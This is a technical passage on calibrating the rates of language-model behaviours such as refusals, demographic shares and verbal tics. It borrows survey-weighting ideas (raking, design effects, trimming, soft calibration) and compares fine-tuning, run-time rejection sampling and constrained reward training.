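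Tests of the method covered 39 occupations in the UK and the US and used four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The targets for gender, race or sentiment were either real employment figures or equal shares. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average gap between a generated share and its target was 0.267 before training. Stating the target in the prompt raised the gap to 0.311. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples in the target proportions reduced it to 0.135, and steering tokens reduced it to 0.085. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed, apart from a drop of about two points in following instructions.

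Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, failed completely to produce equal gender shares. Its average gap was 0.500 for all four models, meaning that each model always chose the same gender for any given occupation. DPO widens the margin between preferred and rejected responses, which tends to push the model towards a single answer.

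Those results are for short responses that name the attribute outright. When the models wrote a "day in the life" story, steering tokens barely changed the gender shares. For Qwen2.5-7B with equal shares as the target, the gender gap stayed at 0.34 for UK occupations and 0.38 for US ones. The gap for sentiment fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure on gender to the model's existing associations between gender and occupation, which become harder to override in longer texts.

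Smith and colleagues had much more success with gender in stories, possibly because CGM scores the finished story, so the training responds whenever the text lacks the intended feature. Their stories were also shorter and started with the character's name.

In principle, steering tokens can produce π\* exactly for options that don't overlap. The model would have to draw each token at the rate π\* assigns to that option on the prompt, then write as πr does when it produces that option. This is poststratification, with the token selecting the group. Jiang and colleagues' method doesn't aim to match πr's writing in this way, because it trains on texts that a model wrote when told which attribute to include, and these may differ from what πr would write without that instruction. A developer with only one overall target would also need to work out the rate for every prompt first.

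### Teaching a model to draw at random

In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) train the more general skill of following a distribution that the prompt describes. Their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, uses prompts that ask for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters.

Training can use soft or hard targets. Soft-target training lists the valid answers with their probabilities and calculates the target probability of each next token. For example, if the answers are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 with equal probability and each digit is a token, the first token should be "1" with probability 0.2, since both 1 and 10 start with it. Hard-target training samples answers from the distribution and fine-tunes on them in the usual way. It needed about ten times as many training steps in the main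 experiments, but when both methods were given the same number of steps, their results were statistically indistinguishable.

Across 12 models with up to 27 billion parameters, both versions cut the sampling error by a median factor of two to four on types of distribution not included in training. Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When Qwen3-14B had to name a random city, animal or food, the share of distinct answers rose from 10.9% to 49.1% with soft targets. When writing multiple-choice questions, most models spread the correct answer more evenly over the four positions, but several produced fewer usable questions.

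Training also substantially lowered scores on arithmetic word problems on average. The combined score of GPT-OSS-20B on five small benchmarks dropped from 0.463 to 0.332 with soft targets, although some larger models improved. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning makes the models reason less. Any calibration training that uses only short responses would carry the same risk.

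In Calibration Fine-Tuning, plain fine-tuning on random draws was enough to teach a distribution, although the method doesn't hold a behavior at a fixed rate and nothing in its loss keeps the model close to πr. The result is encouraging for the simplest way of training towards π\*, which is to filter responses from πr by rejection sampling and fine-tune on the accepted ones. The accepted responses follow π\*, so the training minimizes KL(π\*‖π) and needs no weights. Khalifa and colleagues note that GDC would reduce to this if q were already equal to π\*. However, the evidence from random numbers is indirect, because π\* is a distribution over whole responses.

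Baldelli and colleagues also point out that when the distribution is known explicitly, a random number generator is exact and takes less compute. Likewise, if the developer knows the target shares of steering tokens for a prompt, an ordinary program can draw the token, and the model only has to learn to write text that matches it.

### Correcting responses at run time

A developer can also leave the network's weights unchanged and sample from π\* at run time. Rejection sampling, described earlier, does this exactly. To make refusals more common, the developer keeps every refusal and a share exp(−λ) of other responses on every prompt, without computing Z(x). The developer can change λ at any time without training.

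Rejection takes many more draws to make a rare behavior common than to make a behavior rarer. Raising refusals from 2% to 5% on one prompt takes 2.5 draws per response on average, as calculated earlier. Cutting a verbal tic from 1% of responses to 0.1% takes only 1.01, because the system keeps nearly every response it draws. In either case, a classifier has to check each complete response before the user sees any of it, so the system can't show the text as the model writes it.

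Resampling is a variant that draws a fixed number of responses, K, to the prompt and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ·φ). The developer knows in advance how much computation this takes, and the draws can run in parallel. Resampling also works for a score with no upper limit, where rejection has no fixed maximum weight to divide by. However, the result only approximates π\*. In the refusal example, 92% of groups of four responses contain no refusal, so weighting can't select one. The final refusal rate is 3.6% with four draws and 4.6% with 16, while rejection gets exactly 5% with fewer draws than either.

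Khalifa and colleagues mention a third option, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to a text and accepts or rejects it according to π\*. They warn that the method can be extremely slow and that it is hard to tell when it has converged.

Training takes more compute at the start, but, as Smith and colleagues note, a trained model then uses the same compute per response as the original. At 2.5 draws per response, serving a million responses by rejection takes 1.5 million extra draws. Korbak and colleagues needed only a million samples to raise the share of texts containing "amazing" from one in 10,000 to half, although training also has to compute gradients and their model was small. A busy service would probably soon save more compute than training used. Only training works for a developer who publishes the model's parameters, since other people can run the model without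 the rejection step.

The trained model is less exact, but the developer can combine the methods. Khalifa and colleagues suggest using Markov chain Monte Carlo to close the gap that training leaves, and rejection can do the same for a single rate. Rejection alone would need about 6.8 draws per accepted text to raise the share of women in GPT-2's biographies from 7.4% to 50%. It would need only about 1.4 draws if it started from the GDC-trained model, which writes about women 36.7% of the time. Rejection would correct the share of women but would not undo any other changes that training made to the biographies.

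## What the adjustment costs in precision

When a few responses count for much more than the rest, an average over the sample depends heavily on those few and varies more from one sample to the next. Survey statisticians measure this loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which unequal weights raise the variance of an estimate. A design effect of 2 gives 1,000 weighted responses an effective sample size of 500, meaning they are only as informative as 500 equally weighted responses.

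### Kish's formula

The usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose an outcome y, such as the length of a response, has the same variance σ² whatever the response's weight. The weighted average of n responses then has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², and the plain average has variance σ²/n. Dividing the first by the second gives

design effect = n·Σw²/(Σw)² = 1 + cv²,

where cv is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

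For responses drawn from πr, the calibrated weights are w = π\*/πr, which average one. Their variance is the average of (π\*/πr − 1)² under πr. This is the chi-square divergence of π\* from πr, written χ²(π\*‖πr), and is twice the chi-square distance used earlier. The design effect is therefore 1 + χ²(π\*‖πr). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) derives the same relation for importance sampling, the technique of weighting draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another.

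In the doubt-and-agreement example, raking leaves 850 effective responses out of 1,000, and empirical likelihood leaves 844. Linear weighting leaves 851, the most possible for any weights that meet the targets, because it minimizes the chi-square distance. The choice of distance therefore matters little for precision here.

For a single behavior that moves from rate p to rate t, responses with the behavior get weight t/p and the others get (1−t)/(1−p). The average squared weight is then

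design effect = 1 + (t − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

| Change in rate | Design effect | Effective responses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 1.05 | 956 |
| 1% to 10% | 1.8 | 550 |
| 0.1% to 10% | 10.8 | 93 |
| 10% to 0.1% | 1.1 | 902 |

As with rejection sampling, making a rare behavior common reduces precision far more than making a common one rare, because a few responses have to represent many.

KL divergence can badly understate the loss of precision. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) gives the inequality exp(KL(π\*‖πr)) ≤ 1 + χ²(π\*‖πr). The right-hand side is the design effect, so the design effect is at least the exponential of the KL divergence. When the behavior rate moves from 0.1% to 10%, this lower bound is only 1.44, but the actual design effect is 10.8. *Importance Sampling* (2015) concludes that the number of draws needed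 grows linearly with chi-square and exponentially with KL. A developer who wants to know how many responses to draw should therefore compute chi-square directly.

Weighting still loses less precision than discarding data. Bringing the share of older people in Pew's survey down to 23% by weighting, with equal starting weights, leaves about 5,150 effective respondents out of 5,511, while discarding older respondents at random leaves about 4,600. Rejection sampling to raise refusals from 2% to 5% keeps 400 of 1,000 responses, while weighting leaves 956 effective ones. The design effect cannot exceed the largest weight, because it equals the average of w², which is at most the largest w times the average w, and the average w is one. A cap of U on π/πr therefore also limits the design effect to U.

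### When calibration makes estimates more precise

Kish's formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the documentation for *deffK*, a function that implements it, Valliant, Dever and Kreuter warn against using the formula where unequal weights are more efficient than equal ones. Calibration often creates that situation, because the margins can predict the outcome.

Suppose response length equals a constant, plus a fixed number of words for each behavior present, plus a remainder e that averages zero for every combination of behaviors:

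y = a + b·φ + e.

Calibrated weights reproduce the target t exactly, so the weighted average of y is a + b·t plus the weighted average of e. The first part has no sampling error. If e has the same variance throughout, the variance of the whole estimate is

design effect × (variance of e) / n.

Only the residual variance, which the behaviors don't explain, contributes to the error. Haziza and Beaumont point out that when the margins predict the outcome perfectly, the calibrated estimate is exact.

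If the behaviors explain a share R² of the variance of y, the variance of the calibrated estimate is (1 + cv²)(1 − R²) times that of the unweighted estimate. Calibration therefore improves precision when R² exceeds 1 − 1/(design effect), the proportion by which weighting reduces the effective sample size. Raking the doubt-and-agreement sample reduces it by 15%, so the estimate of average length becomes more precise if doubt and agreement explain more than 15% of the variance in length. The standard error falls by 23% if they explain half the variance and rises by 8% if they explain none. For the move from 0.1% to 10%, the behavior would have to explain more than 91% of the variance for calibration to improve precision.

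Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, give the corresponding formula for groups of respondents and use it to show that, contrary to common belief, weighting can reduce bias without increasing variance. When the groups predict who responds but not the outcome, weighting adds variance and removes no bias. When they predict the outcome but not who responds, it reduces variance. When they predict both, it tends to reduce both bias and variance. How well a variable predicts the outcome therefore matters more than how well it predicts response.

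In simulations reported in *Criteria for choosing between calibration weighting and survey weighting*, calibrating samples of 100 raised the mean squared error by 11% when the margins explained 1% of the outcome's variance. Calibration made almost no difference when they explained 20%, and it cut the error by 46% when they explained half. With samples of 400, the increase when the margins explained 1% was 4%, presumably because larger random samples need less adjustment. The paper recommends estimating the ratio of the error with calibration to the error without it for each outcome, and using the calibration weights only where that ratio is below one. Henry and Valliant (2015) propose a design effect that also accounts for both the spread of the weights and their relation to the outcome.

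With a language model, drawing more responses doesn't shrink the penalty. The unweighted average also estimates a different quantity, since it describes πr and the developer wants to know about π\*. Surveys with strongly unequal selection have a milder version of this problem. Haziza and Beaumont simulated samples of 50 in which the chance of selection varied widely. When the correlation between that chance and the outcome was 0.5, design weights produced nearly five times the variance of an unweighted estimate, but the unweighted estimate was so biased that its total error was larger. Below a correlation of 0.4, the unweighted estimate had the smaller total error.

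### Noise in λ and in the gradients

A developer who fits λ to a sample meets the target exactly in that sample, but only approximately in the model. If the model refuses 2% of the time and the target is 5%, a sample of 1,000 responses contains 20 refusals on average, but about one sample in seven contains 15 or fewer. With 15, the fitted λ is too large, and the tilted policy refuses 6.6% of the time.

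For one yes-or-no behavior, the standard error of the final rate is approximately

t(1 − t) / √(n·p(1 − p)).

That is 1.1 percentage points here with 1,000 draws and 0.1 with 100,000. The design effect doesn't reveal the problem, because 956 effective responses out of 1,000 looks like almost no loss. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) notes that, in general, effective sample size can't fully determine how accurate an estimate of a particular quantity will be. For fitting λ, the number of responses in the sample that show the rarer outcome is more useful.

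Weighted gradients have the same problem. If GDC starts from πr and raises a behavior's rate from 0.1% to 10%, each response with the behavior gets a weight of 100. By Kish's formula, a batch of 256 responses then gives about as much precision as 24 equally weighted ones. 77% of such batches contain no example of the behavior. The noise falls each time GDC updates its sampling policy, because the weights move closer to one.

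The CGM methods draw from the current policy and weight all draws equally, but they too can only learn from behavior that appears in a batch. Smith and colleagues tested this limit on a small simulated model whose outputs fell into two clusters. They tried to halve the probability of the rarer cluster using batches of 100, and rescaled the feature so that the starting error was the same however rare the cluster was. Both methods removed about 80–90% of the error when the cluster began at 1 in 100, and about 50% when it began at 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 1,000, about 90% of batches contain no example of the cluster even before its probability starts to fall, so Smith and colleagues were surprised that the methods worked as well as they did. Results got worse for rarer clusters, though the researchers suspect that larger batches would help. For clusters rarer than 1 in 10, CGM-relax also moved further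 from the original model than necessary.

In another test, CGM accurately raised the rare cluster to 80% of outputs from starting rates as low as 1 in 1,000. Raising the rate was easier than lowering it, the opposite of what Kish's formula implies. The formula gives a design effect of 640 for raising 0.1% to 80%, and barely above 1 for halving 0.1%. But those figures describe a single weighted sample from the original model. During training, the model produces more examples of a behavior as its rate rises and fewer as it falls. For a developer trying to remove a rare habit, the shortage of examples is therefore a bigger problem than the design effect.

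### What the cost becomes after training

Once a network has learned π\*, its responses carry equal weight again, so a thousand of them give the full precision of a sample that size, and drawing more is easy. The lasting drawback is that the model itself has changed.

The design effect limits how far calibration can shift the average of any outcome. The average under π\* differs from the average under πr by the covariance of the outcome with the weights, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. So the average can't shift by more than √(design effect − 1) times the outcome's standard deviation under πr. The limit is 0.21 standard deviations for the move from 2% to 5% refusals, 0.42 for the doubt-and-agreement targets, and 3.1 for the move from 0.1% to 10%. When only one behavior is calibrated, its rate shifts by the full limit, and outcomes less strongly correlated with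 it shift less.

Suppose the model refuses a math problem 2% of the time and gets 60% of its other answers right. Raising refusals to 5% lowers overall accuracy from 58.8% to 57%, a loss of 1.8 points, compared with a limit of about 10.5. The loss is the change in the refusal rate multiplied by the difference in average reward between answers and refusals. If responses with the behavior earn more reward on average than those without it, making the behavior more frequent raises the average reward but also moves the policy further from π0. When πr is the exact optimum of KL-penalized reward training, the adjustment always lowers the combined objective, reward minus penalty, by β·KL(π\*‖πr). With β = 0.1, the doubt-and-agreement targets lower this objective by 0.008 units of reward.

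Even the exact π\* can have less variety than πr if the calibration gives more weight to responses that vary little. More refusals, for instance, usually mean more responses that look alike. Training on a small weighted sample can remove far more variety. If a developer draws 10,000 responses and 10 of them show a rare behavior, a target of 10% makes those 10 texts count as 1,000, and the network may memorize them.

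Degli Esposti (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, found an extreme concentration of this kind when generating artificial populations for city simulations. He drew 100,000 imaginary people with 15 attributes, such as age, income and commuting time, treating every combination as equally likely, then raked them to Italian-style demographic margins. The effective sample size was 1,152, or 1.2% of the draws. The entropy he reports for the weighted population corresponds to about 4,100 equally common profiles, which is still few for 100,000 draws. Degli Esposti concludes that a simulated city of 400,000 would repeat fewer than 1,200 kinds of person, but this exaggerates the repetition because effective sample size doesn't count distinct people.

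His alternative adjusts a tilted distribution directly and redraws the attributes of a pool of people until the pool follows it. Everyone in the pool has equal weight, so the effective sample size is 100,000, and the pool contained 97,025 distinct profiles. Its margins were off by 3% on average, while raking matched them exactly, and it took about half an hour, compared with half a minute for raking. Raking resembles weighting stored responses, and his method resembles training a policy. Weighting a language model's responses would rarely lose as much precision as raking did here, because the raked population started from a uniform distribution and the weights had to supply all the demographic structure. πr already produces sensible text and usually needs a much smaller correction. But the loss grows with the number of attributes, and in a related test the effective share fell from 7.1% with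 12 attributes to 0.12% with 40.

Trained networks can also lose quality in ways that π\* would not. In the wild-animal experiment by Smith and colleagues, calibration raised the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 15.9 to 21.0. They also calibrated Genie2, a model that designs protein structures, to match the mix of shapes found in nature. The match improved nearly fivefold, but the share of designs that failed a plausibility check rose to 14%. That was still far below the 74% that failed with the usual way of getting more variety, which is to add noise during sampling.

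### Trimming and clipping

Survey statisticians often reduce large weights after calibrating. Haziza and Beaumont describe the standard method, called trimming, which lowers every weight above a threshold to that threshold and multiplies the others by a common factor to keep the sum of the weights unchanged. Trimming makes the estimates vary less but biases them, and a badly chosen threshold can increase the total error. A threshold that suits one question may also be wrong for another in the same survey.

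Trimming the raked doubt-and-agreement weights at 1.5 affects only the responses that voice doubt without agreeing, whose weight was 1.909. The effective sample size rises from 850 to 925, but doubt falls from its 35% target to 29.4%, and agreement rises from its 45% target to 48.9%. This may be acceptable to an analyst studying an unrelated outcome, but it defeats the purpose for a developer who calibrates to hit those rates. Calibrating again afterwards restores the rates but can push weights back over the threshold, as Haziza and Beaumont note. The bounded distances described earlier avoid this by imposing the limit and the targets together.

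Reward training already uses a technique similar to trimming. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) generate a batch of responses and then update the model several times on that batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, so the algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. These ratios are importance weights, like π\*/πr. PPO clips them, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which prevents a few tokens from dominating an update but introduces some bias.

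Trimming lowers a respondent's large weight to a threshold and spreads the excess over the other respondents. PPO's clipping instead drops a well-rewarded token from the update once training has made it more than 1.2 times as likely, and it leaves the other tokens' weights unchanged. Clipping is also meant to keep each update small, whereas trimming is only meant to improve an estimate.

Trimming weights introduces a bias that a survey cannot remove, but a developer can remove it by sampling again from the trained model. Suppose a developer wants to raise the rate of a behavior from 0.1% to 10% but trims all weights at 20. The first round of training then aims for a rate of 2%. If the developer draws new responses from the trained model, reaching 10% takes a weight of only 5, which needs no trimming. The two rounds have design effects of 1.36 and 1.33, compared with 10.8 for a single untrimmed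 round. In principle the result is exactly π\*, because each round only rescales the responses with and without the behavior. In practice the first round still has just 10 examples of the behavior in every 10,000 draws, and if the network learns to copy those, the second round will copy them too.

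## Constraining many behaviors at once

A list of targets that covers refusals, doubt, agreement, answer length and a few verbal tics, each split by topic or language, soon has dozens of entries. The formula for π\* stays the same, with one multiplier per target, but the multipliers become much harder to find, and targets can conflict in ways that are hard to spot in advance.

### Targets that no weights can meet

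Each response has a feature vector, which lists its scores on all the features. Weighting a sample can only produce averages of the vectors in it. These averages form the convex hull of the vectors, and no weighting can reach a target outside it.

With many features, every pair of targets can be attainable even when the whole set is not. Suppose the features are being short, citing sources and listing every exception, and that many responses have each pair of these features but none has all three. Weighting the responses can then give any two features a rate of 80% each. It can't give all three that rate, because the rates would add up to 240%, and the total can't exceed 200% when no response has more than two of the features.

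A linear program can check whether suitable weights exist. If the targets are outside the hull, some combination of the features is lower in every response than the targets require. In the example, that combination is the plain sum. The dual D(λ) then rises without limit as the multipliers grow along that combination, so fitting never converges, but the growing multipliers show which targets conflict.

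For a unique fit, Smith and colleagues require that the targets lie strictly inside the hull of the sampled vectors and that no feature be redundant. If one feature marks refusals and another marks non-refusals, adding the same number to both multipliers changes nothing after normalization, so infinitely many sets of multipliers describe the same π\*. Newton's method then breaks down because the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the individual multipliers can't be interpreted. CGM-relax avoids this problem because its dual contains an extra term, −(η/4) times the sum of the squared multipliers, which makes the solution unique.

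### Ten effective responses out of 100,000

Suppose πr shows each of k independent behaviors in half of its responses, and the developer wants each in 80%. The calibrated policy keeps the behaviors independent, so each one adds 0.193 nats to the KL divergence and multiplies the design effect by 1.36.

| Behaviors | KL(π\*‖πr) in nats | Design effect | Effective responses per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
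| 1 | 0.19 | 1.36 | 73,500 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 22 | 4,600 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 469 | 213 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 10,100 | 10 |

Smith and colleagues simulated this case with a small diffusion model, using 100,000 samples to fit λ. CGM-reward, which needs the fitted λ, worked well with fewer than 10 constraints. With more than 30, the fit usually had no solution because the targets fell outside the convex hull of the samples. CGM-relax, which does not require this fit, still removed most of the error with 1,000 constraints.

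The fit therefore fails at about the point where the effective sample size drops below the number of constraints. Smith and colleagues don't draw this connection, and it is only a rough guide, because the design effect measures precision and not whether a solution exists. A direct count supports the same conclusion. With 50 behaviors, an average rate of 80% requires some responses to show at least 40 of them, and 100,000 draws contain about one such response.

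CGM-relax avoids the problem because it never has to reach the targets by reweighting a single sample. At each step, it drew 10,000 new samples and moved the model a little. That many samples can estimate any one rate to within about half a percentage point, regardless of the number of rates. However, the resulting model was further from the original than π\* is, and the gap grew in proportion to the number of constraints. CGM-relax also beat CGM-reward when Smith and colleagues gave CGM-reward the true λ, so fitting λ is not the only difficulty. This may be because CGM-relax keeps adjusting its bonuses to the remaining error.

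The design effect of 10,100 is partly due to the choice of distance. For 30 behaviors, positive weights chosen to minimize the design effect would reduce it to about 780 by favoring responses that show many of the behaviors at once. This would make independent behaviors correlated.

More modest targets are much easier to meet. Raising 30 independent behaviors from 2% to 5% gives a design effect of only 3.8, so 100,000 responses would still be worth about 26,000 unweighted ones. If the 30 behaviors always occur together, moving all of them increases the design effect no more than moving one, but pulling correlated behaviors in opposite directions increases it a lot.

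The same limit appeared in the protein experiment, which used real models. Smith and colleagues wanted designs with a natural mix of two structural elements, helices and strands. They wrote this goal as up to 99 constraints, each fixing the share of designs in which both elements stay below certain cutoffs. With 2,500 samples, they could fit λ only after reducing the constraints to 15. The original models rarely produced designs with many strands, so the sample probably had too few of them to reach the targets. With 15 constraints, CGM-reward halved the distance between the Genie2 model's mix and the natural one, while CGM-relax cut it nearly fivefold. CGM-reward may have done worse partly because it had to drop constraints. However, it produced fewer implausible Genie2 designs.

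### Soft calibration

Survey statisticians also have trouble with long lists of margins. Gao, Yang and Kim (2022), in *Soft calibration for selection bias problems under mixed-effects models*, warn that matching many irrelevant variables exactly can produce enormous weights. They therefore match some variables exactly and others approximately, using a model of the outcome to decide which variables to match exactly.

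For a few important variables, they assume nothing about how strongly each affects the outcome. Any mismatch in such a variable could cause an unlimited error, so the weighted sample has to match its margin exactly. For the rest, which might be indicators for hundreds of small districts, they assume that the effects scatter around zero with variance σu². A mismatch then adds only σu² times its square to the expected squared error. If the outcome's remaining noise has variance σe² and the district effects are independent, the best weights minimize

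Σ(w − 1)² + (σu²/σe²) × (sum of the squared mismatches),

subject to the exact margins. If the districts hardly differ, σu² is small and the weights almost ignore them. If they differ a lot, the match is nearly exact. Gao and colleagues show that the resulting estimate equals the best linear unbiased prediction under their model, and they link the method to ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero.

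CGM-relax makes the same trade-off. It uses KL divergence instead of the squared distance between weights, and η corresponds to σe²/σu². The extra term in its dual is a ridge penalty on the multipliers.

For small changes, CGM-relax closes a share v/(v + η/2) of the gap to a target, where v is the variance of the feature under πr. When features are correlated, the same formula applies to each combination of features that varies independently of the others. The penalty therefore leaves gaps mostly in combinations that hardly vary among the responses, where closing the gap would require extreme weights.

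The earlier example of hedging and the word "might" shows the effect. Both start at 20%, with targets of 22% and 18%, and exact calibration gives responses that hedge without "might" a weight of 4.2. With η = 0.02, the CGM-relax optimum has 21.1% hedging and 18.9% "might", and that weight falls to 2.5. The KL divergence from πr drops from 0.033 to 0.011 nats, so the developer gets a little over half of each change with a third of the divergence. If hedging were the only target, the same η would achieve about 94% of the change.

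Smith and colleagues use a single η for all targets. Following the survey method, a developer could instead give each squared miss its own weight, with a very large one for the overall refusal rate and small ones for the refusal rate in each of 200 combinations of topic and language. The ridge penalty then amounts to assuming in advance that most of those combinations need little correction of their own.

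*Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) describes soft calibration methods that survey researchers also use, which match interactions between variables only approximately. It compares raking with a multilevel regression model, which shrinks the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. The data come from a Twitter survey of 4,364 married women, 46% of whom had kept their surnames. After adjustment to the US population, the share is 26% with raking and 29% with the multilevel model. Many of the raking weights are more than 30 times the average weight, and the raked estimate has a standard error about 31% larger. However, the multilevel model leaves the combination of education and decade of marriage badly out of balance, while raking balances it even though it isn't a target. A developer who uses soft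 targets should check the rates in subgroups for the same reason.

### Matching a whole distribution

Some requirements concern more than an average. A model that writes 100 words half the time and 300 words the other half meets a target of 200 words on average, but it never writes a 200-word answer.

*Joint calibration estimators for totals and quantiles* describes how Harms and Duchesne extended calibration in 2006 to quantiles, such as the median. A quantile can be expressed as a rate. For a median length of 200 words, the feature is 1 for answers of at most 200 words and 0 for longer ones, and the target is 50%. Since a sample may contain no answer of exactly 200 words, the method interpolates. If the nearest lengths are 190 and 230 words, the feature is 0.25 for the 230-word answer instead of 0. One set of weights can match both totals and quantiles.

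A developer could set targets for several cutoffs in this way, for example 25% of answers with at most 100 words, 50% with at most 200 and 75% with at most 400. If these are the only targets, the method is poststratification into four length groups, so the probability of a given length jumps at the cutoffs.

Cutoffs become unmanageable when several quantities must match jointly, since ten cutoffs for each of three quantities make 1,000 combinations. Diamant and Trippe (2026), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Feature Distributions with MMD Finetuning*, call the approach impractical beyond three dimensions. Their alternative, kernel CGM, uses examples of the desired feature values. For answer length, the developer needs only a list of lengths, perhaps measured on answers from π0.

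Kernel CGM replaces the squared miss in CGM-relax with the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two feature values are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two model outputs, plus the average similarity between two target examples, minus twice the average similarity between an output and an example. For two numbers u and v, Diamant and Trippe use the kernel ½(|u| + |v| − |u − v|). The squared MMD then becomes

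E|X − Y| − ½E|X − X′| − ½E|Y − Y′|,

where E stands for an average, X and X′ are two lengths from the model and Y and Y′ are two from the target list. If every target answer has 200 words, the model that alternates between 100 and 300 gets 100 − 50 − 0 = 50, whereas a model that always writes 200 words gets zero. For a single quantity, this formula equals the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, added up over every possible cutoff. Kernel CGM therefore acts like a soft version of quantile calibration with a cutoff at every length. If the kernel is the plain product of the two values, only the averages matter, and the method reduces to CGM-relax.

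During training, the method compares each response with the rest of the batch and with the target examples. The update discourages responses whose features resemble the batch more than the examples, so the model produces less of whatever it currently overproduces. As in the other CGM methods, the features can come from any program or classifier.

Diamant and Trippe tested the method on molecules, proteins and DNA, but not on text. In one experiment, they adapted a model with a million parameters to resemble 174 known antibiotics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the antibiotics made the model produce many chemically invalid molecules. Kernel CGM matched the target distribution of chemical substructures better and increased the share of valid molecules. It also did better than CGM-relax, which could match only the average frequency of each substructure. The result is encouraging for small target sets,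 but large language models are far larger than this model and generate text instead of molecules.

### Limits instead of exact targets

Often a developer only needs a rate to stay within a limit, such as refusing at most 3% of harmless requests. If πr refuses 2%, nothing has to change. If it refuses 5%, the closest permitted policy refuses exactly 3%, because a lower rate would increase the divergence from πr.

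For an upper limit, the tilt can be written as exp(−λ·φ). On a single prompt, λ is 0.53 if the refusal rate under πr starts at 5% and zero if it starts at 2%. A negative λ would make refusals more common, which an upper limit never requires. Multipliers for upper limits must therefore be zero or positive, and they are zero whenever the rate ends up below its limit. Which limits bind depends on the other constraints.

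Raking needs a change to handle limits. In the doubt-and-agreement example, doubt appears in 20% of responses from πr and agreement in 60%. If the developer wants doubt in at least 35% of responses and agreement in at most 55%, raising doubt to 35% also lowers agreement to 53.4%. The agreement limit therefore needs no multiplier, even though πr violates it.

Plain raking gets this wrong if it starts with agreement. It first lowers agreement to 55%, then raises doubt to 35%, which pushes agreement down to 49.2%. Both limits now hold, so the procedure stops. Agreement ends up 4.2 points lower than necessary, and the divergence is 0.065 nats instead of 0.061.

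Dykstra's correction fixes this by storing the factors that each constraint last applied and removing them before applying that constraint again. When the procedure returns to agreement, it removes the earlier reduction, which puts agreement at 54.3%. This is within the limit, so agreement gets no factor, and the next doubt step reaches the right answer. In the dual, the correction lets a multiplier fall back to zero when other constraints have made it unnecessary. Exact targets don't need the correction, because removing the old factor and then rescaling to the target gives the same result as rescaling directly.

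### Limits during reward training

Most research on constraining language models concerns reward training. The usual goal is to maximize reward minus β·KL(π‖π0) while keeping an average cost, such as a harmfulness score, below a limit. The best policy multiplies π0's probabilities by exp((reward − λ·cost)/β) and renormalizes them, so the remaining task is to find λ.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, showed how to find the multipliers λ before training. Earlier methods retrained the model for each new λ or kept changing λ during training. Their method samples responses from π0, scores them for reward and safety, and minimizes a convex function of λ computed from those scores alone. It then trains the model once, using the fitted combination of reward and safety scores as the reward. Huang, Li and colleagues assume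 that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. The multipliers are unique only if no combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone. CGM-reward also fits first and trains afterwards.

Fitting λ this way can require far more samples than calibrating πr, because the weights on responses from π0 have to account for the whole reward as well as the safety correction. With β = 0.1, two responses that differ in reward by 1 get weights that differ by a factor of about 22,000. Responses drawn from πr already reflect the reward, so their weights only have to supply the correction.

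Primal-dual methods adjust the policy and the multipliers together. The policy takes a step to increase reward minus λ·cost, then each multiplier, λ, rises if its cost exceeds the limit and falls if it doesn't. But λ keeps rising until the policy complies, and by then it is too high, so the policy overshoots.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple game in which one player changes x to raise x·y and the other changes y to lower it. If both take steps of size α, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) with each step. With α = 0.1, it grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Convergence guarantees for such methods often cover only the average over all steps, but developers deploy the model from the last step.

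Their optimistic method predicts where the process is heading. In the practical version, each update to λ uses twice the current violation minus the previous one, so its growth slows as soon as the violation starts to shrink. They prove that the last policy and its multipliers approach the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin, and that π0 gives every response at least some minimum probability. That minimum is tiny for long texts, so the guaranteed rate may be very slow. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only that training ends near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

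In a toy problem with two possible responses and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the optimistic method converged and the plain one kept oscillating. A linear approximation suggests that simultaneous plain updates would also converge in this problem with steps smaller than about 0.24. Li and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one safety constraint. The optimistic version satisfied the constraint, while the plain version ended with worse safety. They deliberately chose large steps to make the plain method unstable, so the experiment shows that the optimistic method tolerates large steps better, but not that it performs better when both methods are well tuned.

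λ can also be applied at run time, with no training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, fit λ on a small set of prompts. Since the average cost can only fall as λ rises, a binary search finds the right value. The system then generates several responses to each request and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ·cost.

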